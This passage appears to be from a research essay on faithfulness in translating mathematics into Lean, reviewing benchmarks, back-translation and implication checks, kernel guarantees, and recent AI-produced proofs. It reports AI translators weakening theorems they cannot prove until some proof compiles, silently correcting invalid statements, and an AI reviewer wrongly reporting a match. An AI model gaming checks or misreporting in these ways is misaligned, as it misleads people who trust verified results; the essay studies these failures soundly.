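*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* provides phrase-level links between informal and Lean statements, which could help researchers decide which parts of the text correspond. Four experts spent about eight person-months annotating 4,982 links in 460 pairs of statements. About a quarter of the links involve earlier context or unstated assumptions, so the matching text may lie outside the theorem. Corresponding parts can also have different roles. In one Putnam problem, the Lean statement uses the type `Finset ℝ` to make a set finite, while the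 Isabelle statement allows any set of real numbers and adds the hypothesis `finite X`.

The model can also recover the original meaning from tokens that the researchers did not replace. A 12-token statement has 4,095 possible combinations of one or more tokens to replace, even at a single layer. Testing them all and reporting the best would inflate the result, so researchers should choose the combination using different theorems from the ones they report results on.

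Longer outputs give the model more chances to make errors unrelated to the swap, which would make the swap's effect harder to see. If a Lean statement requires ten choices and the model gets each right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole statement right only about 60% of the time.

In research mathematics, a theorem's Lean statement may contain almost none of its meaning. *MechAlign* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a project whose main theorem is written simply as `theorem main : MainStatement`. A reader has to follow 23 other declarations in the project to understand it. A researcher could replace every activation in that line without changing the activations where the model first processed the theorem's meaning. The experiment should therefore start with single properties, then move on to short phrases and quantifiers, and only then to whole research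 theorems.

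## What would notation-specific representations mean for autoformalization and for trust in proofs?

Nobody has yet run the swap experiment on theorems, so we can only infer what either answer would mean in practice. The answer affects which mistakes to expect in translation. A finished Lean proof is equally valid whichever answer is right, but readers still need to know what statement it proves.

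### If the representations are separate

A model with separate representations for each notation has to translate using correspondences it learned in training, such as the one between "is even" and `Even`. It should do well on common phrases and badly on rare ones. It should do especially badly on new definitions, such as that of "tolven", because it would not have learned any Lean counterpart for them. Practice with Lean proofs should do little to improve the model's mathematics in English, because it would store what it learned in a form it can use only in Lean.

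The evidence on these predictions is mixed. Rewording a theorem mostly affected whether the resulting Lean compiled, and had less effect on the Lean's meaning. Theorems that need new definitions do seem much harder. *SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested systems on 178 theorems from postgraduate courses and research, whose reference solutions need an average of 4.5 supporting declarations before the theorem itself. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and tools for searching Mathlib and compiling code, wrote Lean that compiled for 61.8% of the theorems, but Lean that both compiled and had the right meaning for only 11.2%. On ProofNet's shorter theorems, which need no supporting declarations, the gap between the two rates averaged 2.1 percentage points across 16 models.

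The tools also test whether a poor command of Lean is the main problem. If it were, search and error messages should have removed most of the failures. For Opus 4.8, these tools raised the share of code that compiled by 41.6 percentage points, but the share with the right meaning by only 8.4.

This result could reflect separate representations, or it could reflect the task, which required the systems to write a proof as well as a statement. A system that cannot prove the intended theorem can weaken it until some proof compiles. Of the 110 outputs from the best system that compiled, 20 had the right meaning, 20 followed from the intended theorem but failed the tests for implying it, five showed the reverse pattern, and 65 failed in both directions. The imbalance between the 20 and the five is what one would expect if the system sometimes weakened theorems it could not prove.

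### If the representations are shared

A model with shared representations could learn a definition from an English textbook and use it in Lean as soon as it knew the Lean name, and training on formal proofs could improve its informal mathematics. But if it misunderstood a concept, its English and Lean versions would agree and both be wrong.

One likely error is to translate a flawed statement as the familiar true one. Suppose a student writes, "If the square of a natural number n is even, then n is odd," which differs from a well-known theorem by one word. A model whose shared features mainly capture "the theorem about even squares" might write that theorem in Lean. Lean would accept a proof of it, and the student would conclude that the original sentence was correct. A model that relied on learned word pairings would be safer here, since it would turn "odd" into `Odd`.

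### Silent correction

In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) measured how often translators make this kind of error, which they call silent correction. They took 12,784 reasoning steps from solutions that human experts had judged error-free, for problems ranging from school arithmetic to olympiads. A language model then altered each step slightly to make it invalid. For example, "if a > b and b > c, then a > c" might become "if a > b and b > c, then c > a".

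Eight systems translated both versions of each step into Lean, and a prover tried to prove and to refute every translation. When the prover proves the translation of an invalid step, the translator has silently corrected it. When the prover refutes the translation of a valid step, the translator has introduced an error. Cornish and colleagues combine these into a lower bound on how often a translator is unfaithful:

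$$\text{lower bound} = \tfrac{1}{2}(e + c) + f,$$

where *e* is the share of valid steps with an introduced error, *c* the share of altered steps with a silent correction, and *f* the share of all inputs for which the system produced no valid Lean.

Four of the systems were models with 7 or 8 billion parameters fine-tuned for translation, and all four often corrected errors silently. Goedel, the strongest of them, introduced the fewest errors into valid steps but had the highest rate of silent correction on the three harder problem sets. The four general-purpose models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen Plus) silently corrected fewer errors than the fine-tuned ones.

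Part of the pattern among the fine-tuned models comes from how often they write valid Lean, because a translator can silently correct a step only if its Lean is valid. Suppose one translator writes valid Lean for 90% of the altered steps and corrects 40% of those, while another writes valid Lean for 50% and corrects 60% of those. The first silently corrects 36% of all altered steps and the second 30%, although the second corrects a larger share of the steps it translates into valid Lean. Goedel wrote valid Lean more often than the other fine-tuned models, which would have raised its correction rate. But the general-purpose models also wrote valid Lean more often than most of the fine-tuned ones, so this cannot explain why the general-purpose models had lower correction rates.

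The results fit the prediction about shared representations, but they don't favour it over a simpler explanation. Cornish and colleagues suggest that silent correction is a side effect of training models to produce correct Lean. A model trained that way could represent the error accurately and still write something provable. If shared representations were the main cause, one might expect the general-purpose models to correct errors at least as much, since they have probably learned more connections between English and Lean. But nobody has measured the sharing in any of these models.

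Some silent corrections make the altered statement provable without restoring the familiar one. In one problem, where 3ˣ = 5, the alteration changed a 45 to 51. Kimina, another of the fine-tuned models, made x a real number in the original version but a natural number in the altered one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

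The benchmark's labels seem reliable. Three language models judged 97.8% of the alterations effective, and human annotators agreed with one of those models on 95.9% of a sample. A good score doesn't prove that a translator is faithful, because a system that wrote 0 = 0 for every valid step and 0 = 1 for every invalid one would score perfectly.

### Translating back into English

A common way to check a Lean statement is to have a model translate it back into English and compare the result with the original sentence. If *F* is the translation into Lean and *G* the translation back, the check is whether

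$$G(F(s)) \approx s$$

for a sentence *s*. This holds whenever *G* reverses *F*, even if *F* changes the meaning.

In the subtraction example, a word-for-word translation turns the true English sentence about natural numbers into a false Lean line, a − b + b = a on ℕ. Translating that line word for word back into English returns the original sentence, so the check passes.

Translating a statement into Lean and back is a weak check when the same model does both, whether its representations are shared across notations or separate. If they are shared, a model that misunderstands subtraction on ℕ will make the same mistake when writing Lean and when reading it. If they are separate, the model may have learned the same wrong translation in both directions. Using a different model to translate back would help, although models with similar training data may make similar mistakes.

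Translating a formal statement back into prose can also hide an error by correcting it. If a Lean theorem is named `even_of_even_sq` but its conclusion is `Even (n * 2)`, a model may describe the theorem the name suggests rather than the one stated. Removing names and comments before translating would reduce this problem.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) found that back-translation caught 58.9% of Lean statements whose meaning had drifted from the English and wrongly flagged 3% of the faithful ones. It caught only 40% of errors in types. The method may perform worse in practice, because fixed rules, rather than a model, introduced the errors in this test. When a model checks its own translation, whatever caused an error is also present when it translates back into English.

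### Testing a statement by its consequences

Another approach is to check what a Lean statement implies and what implies it. Mohammad and Sheikh have a language model write a set of test statements, or probes, from the English sentence and predict how each should relate to a faithful translation. Some probes are special cases that should follow from the theorem, while others target mistakes such as a dropped hypothesis or quantifiers in the wrong order. A system translates the probes into Lean, which has 30 seconds to settle each implication. The score is one minus the weighted share of probes that behave differently than predicted.

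A translation of a theorem can be provable and still be wrong. For example, a continuous function f on a non-empty compact set has a maximum, meaning that there is an x in the set with f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in the set. If the translation swaps the quantifiers, the statement becomes "for every y there is an x with f(y) ≤ f(x)", which is true of any function because x can equal y.

On pairs with known errors, the methods compared as follows.

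| Check | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts the statement as well formed | 11.4% | 2% |
| Lean can prove it | 41.2% | 3% |
| Back-translation | 58.9% | 3% |
| A language model's verdict | 63.3% | 3% |
| Implication tests | 89.6% | 3% |

Mohammad and Sheikh also used the score to improve a translator. The system produced four candidates for each theorem and kept the one with the best score. If none scored well, it showed the translator a failed probe and asked it to try again. This reduced the share of outputs with the wrong meaning from 19.4% to 10.3%. When the system only chose among candidates, without a second attempt, the share levelled off at about 14%.

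The approach has the same weakness as logical equivalence, which holds between any two theorems. With unlimited time, Lean could derive every true probe from a true statement that mistranslates the theorem. In the running example, "7² is odd" could be a probe because it follows from the theorem, but Lean can also prove it by calculating 49, without using the translation. The method therefore depends on the prover being too weak to find most such proofs. Mohammad and Sheikh want stronger provers, because 63% of the false alarms on a set of real translations came from implications that Lean could not settle. With stronger provers, however, the method might also miss more errors, just as BEq+ wrongly accepted more pairs when it used a better prover.

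One of their own examples casts further doubt on the method. The English theorem is that a group homomorphism is injective if its kernel is trivial, meaning that only the identity maps to the identity. The Lean version replaced groups with monoids, whose elements need not have inverses. It passed the implication tests, and only a separate comparison of types flagged the change. Mohammad and Sheikh class the change as a difference in convention, which by their definition no implication test can reveal. But the theorem is false for monoids, so the two versions differ in meaning. For example, a homomorphism from the natural numbers under addition can send 0 to 0 and every other number to 1, where 1 + 1 counts as 1. Only 0 maps to 0, but the homomorphism is not injective because 1 and 2 both map to 1. The workshop paper also has some inconsistencies, including a breakdown of its 2,183 test pairs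 that adds up to 2,132.

Han and colleagues avoid much of the logical problem by preparing the implications and their proofs in advance. For each theorem *T*, mathematicians review a reference version in Lean and a set of consequences *S*₁, …, *S*ₙ, called shadows, that are together equivalent to it. A new translation $\hat T$ passes if it compiles and

$$\hat T \Rightarrow S_i \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad S_1 \wedge \dots \wedge S_n \Rightarrow \hat T.$$

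For the theorem "n² is even if and only if n is even", the shadows could be the two directions, and a translation that contained only one would fail to imply the other. Since 77% of the prepared proofs need only a single Lean command, they leave little room for proving a theorem from scratch.

For six systems, two mathematicians judged the outputs that compiled and found that only 17.8% had the right meaning. Their judgments give a standard for comparing the methods.

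| Method | Agreement with experts | Correct translations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything that compiles | 17.8% | 100% |
| Reject everything | 82.2% | 0% |
| Majority of nine verdicts from three language models | 78.5% | 9.3% |
| BEq+ | 80.6% | 18.6% |
| Shadows | 98.8% | 93.0% |

The second row follows from the 17.8% and serves as a baseline for the others. The language models and BEq+ agreed with the experts less often than a method that rejected every translation would have. The shadows did much better, and every translation they accepted was correct. However, they require an expert-reviewed Lean version of the theorem, so they can compare translators on a benchmark but cannot check the first translation of a new theorem.

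### Linking phrases to code

Matching each phrase in a statement to its formal counterpart can show where a translation goes wrong. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, models receive an English statement, its Lean version and the relevant context. They link each part of the English to the corresponding Lean, mark anything without a counterpart, and label each link faithful or unfaithful. The benchmark, FaithAlign, has 460 statement pairs, 296 of which contain at least one error.

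In one pair from ProofNet, the textbook theorem is about vector spaces over the real or complex numbers, but the Lean version covers only the complex case. The theorem mentions only a space V, and the textbook introduces the two kinds of numbers much earlier. ProofNet accepted this version, and outside experts later corrected it.

GPT-6 Astra scored highest of eight models at finding errors, at 47.8%. The score combines the share of errors it found with the share of its reports that were right, and gives partial credit for marking roughly the right text. It found every error in 34.3% of the faulty translations, but in only 4.5% of those with two or more errors. Yet its verdicts on whether translations were faithful had a balanced accuracy of 93.1%, which is the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful pairs. A model can reject a faulty translation after finding just one of its errors.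 Such a model is useful for deciding which translations to reject, but someone who fixes only the errors it reports will often leave others in place.

Even after three attempts at the check, the models had on average missed nearly two thirds of the errors.

A second test removed the textbook context and the stated assumptions, which left 85 pairs that nobody could judge from the remaining text. Astra recognised only 28.2% of them as undecidable. When the context was present, it correctly judged both a faithful and an unfaithful reading of the same statement in 96.9% of cases. So Astra tended to supply its own assumption when the text left the choice open. This is a risk for any check by a language model, whatever its internal representations. If the translator and the checker make the same unstated assumption, the checker will approve the translation.

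### What the kernel guarantees

When Lean accepts a proof, its kernel has checked that the proof establishes the formal statement. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how, so the proof is just as valid if the model that wrote it has entirely separate representations of English and Lean, or even found the proof by guessing.

The guarantee holds only relative to the logic, axioms and definitions that the proof uses, as Jiang and colleagues explain. For example, in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits reports finding a text-splitting function that gave one answer in Lean's logic and another in compiled code. The company used the command `native_decide`, which lets a proof rely on compiled code, to turn the mismatch into a contradiction, from which it "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

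The bug was outside the kernel, because `native_decide` adds the compiled result as an extra axiom. Lean's `#print axioms` command lists that axiom, so readers can run it to see that the proof relies on more than the standard axioms. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days. Kernels can also have bugs, and Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*, a short news summary, mentions one that briefly caused a kernel to accept a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in summer 2026. Checking a proof with several independently written kernels reduces this risk.

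None of these checks shows that the formal statement means what readers think it means, or that the English account beside it describes the same theorem. Shen and colleagues found a mismatch in a collection of AI-generated mathematics from OpenAI. One manuscript proves the existence of a two-dimensional shape built from points, edges and triangles, with certain other properties. The Lean theorem states that a shape with those other properties exists, but doesn't require it to be two-dimensional. A hasty reader might take the number n in the Lean definition of the shape for its dimension, but n is the number of vertices.

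OpenAI states in its project notes that the Lean version leaves out the dimension. GPT-6 Astra, which had access to the whole project, still reported in its review that the Lean theorem matched the manuscript. The kernel correctly verified the Lean theorem, but that theorem is weaker than the one in the manuscript.

### The invariant subspace counterexample

On December 2, 2026, Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem, both as a paper and as a Lean proof. Hilbert spaces are vector spaces with lengths and angles, and they can have infinitely many dimensions. A Hilbert space is separable if, roughly, a countable set of its vectors comes close to every vector in it. A bounded linear operator on a Hilbert space moves vectors linearly and stretches none by more than a fixed factor. A subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a vector out of it, and closed if it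 contains the limits of its sequences. The question was whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. An internal Claude model found an operator that has none, so the answer is no.

Antipov (2026), in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* ("5 pages against a century of research"), reported that the machine check had succeeded and that it was now the scientific community's turn to respond. These are separate steps. For *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself, a small independent site, rebuilt the Lean proof and ran it through three kernels, all of which accepted it. The site also traced the 55,855 definitions and theorems on which the results depend and found only Lean's three standard axioms. These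 checks settle whether the formal statement has a proof.

The site expanded the definitions in the formal statement to find out what it means. The space is a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space, the operator is linear and bounded, and the subspaces are closed. Without "closed", the theorem would be false, because for any operator T and any nonzero vector x, the finite linear combinations of x, Tx, T²x and so on form an invariant subspace. This subspace has at most countably many dimensions, which is too few to fill an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space. The site also proved this in Lean. A translator that dropped "closed" would therefore have produced a statement that no correct proof could establish.

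Other mistakes would have gone unnoticed. A Banach space has lengths but need not have angles, and mathematicians found operators without closed invariant subspaces on some Banach spaces in the 1980s. If the Lean statement had required only a Banach space, it would have been true but already known, and the kernel would have accepted a proof of it. Only someone who read the statement would have noticed that it did not answer the question about Hilbert spaces.

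Another way to check a formal statement is to compare it with an independently written version. Google DeepMind's *Invariant Subspace Problem*, in the *Formal Conjectures* collection, states the problem for separable Hilbert spaces of dimension at least 2, whereas Anthropic's version requires infinite dimension. Anthropic's theorem settles both versions, because a counterexample can exist only in infinite dimensions. In a complex space of finite dimension 2 or more, every operator has an eigenvector, and the line through it is an invariant subspace.

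No kernel has checked the prose paper. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and improved its presentation, and journal review is pending. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has also published a detailed explanation of the construction. If the paper contained a gap, the Lean proof would still establish the theorem. But if the two used different arguments, readers of the paper would be learning one that no kernel had checked. The paper also helps check the formal statement, because it gives mathematicians who don't read Lean a clear account of what Anthropic intended to prove.

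The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released in November 2026, came without such a paper. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published 17 million lines of Lean with a four-page explanation. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich accepted the computer's check of the proof, but when asked whether he understood it, he answered, "Not yet." IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that experts also had to confirm that the code stated the problem correctly. For that, they need to read only the final statement and the definitions it uses. In Shen and colleagues' example, these made up 24 of the project's 4,550 declarations.

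### What an internal test could add

Probing a model's activations could help explain why a translation is wrong. For the student's sentence about even squares, researchers could train a probe to distinguish "then n is odd" from "then n is even" and apply it while the model reads the sentence. If the probe detects "odd" but the model writes `Even n`, the model probably represented the error, then lost or corrected it while writing Lean. In that case, training on invalid statements, as Cornish and colleagues suggest, might help. If the probe detects "even", the model misread the sentence, and training it to write Lean more literally might not be enough.

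An internal test could also help people decide which translations to read first. Suppose a model translates 1,000 theorems and gets 100 wrong. A test that flags 80% of the wrong translations and 5% of the right ones would flag 80 + 45 = 125 translations. Reviewers could correct 80 errors by reading an eighth of the translations. The 875 they did not read would still contain 20 errors, or about 2.3%. That error rate might be acceptable for training data, but it would be too high to justify accepting the statement of a famous theorem without reading it.

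Even with an accurate test, matching activations show only that a model treats two statements alike, and the statements may still differ in meaning. A model that fails to account for how Lean subtracts natural numbers might represent a true English sentence and its false Lean translation almost identically. The test would then report a close match even though the translation was wrong. Researchers would also have to calibrate the test on pairs that people had already judged, and they could not run it on models whose developers keep activations private. The meaning of a Lean statement depends on the definitions it uses, which anyone can inspect without access to the model that wrote it.
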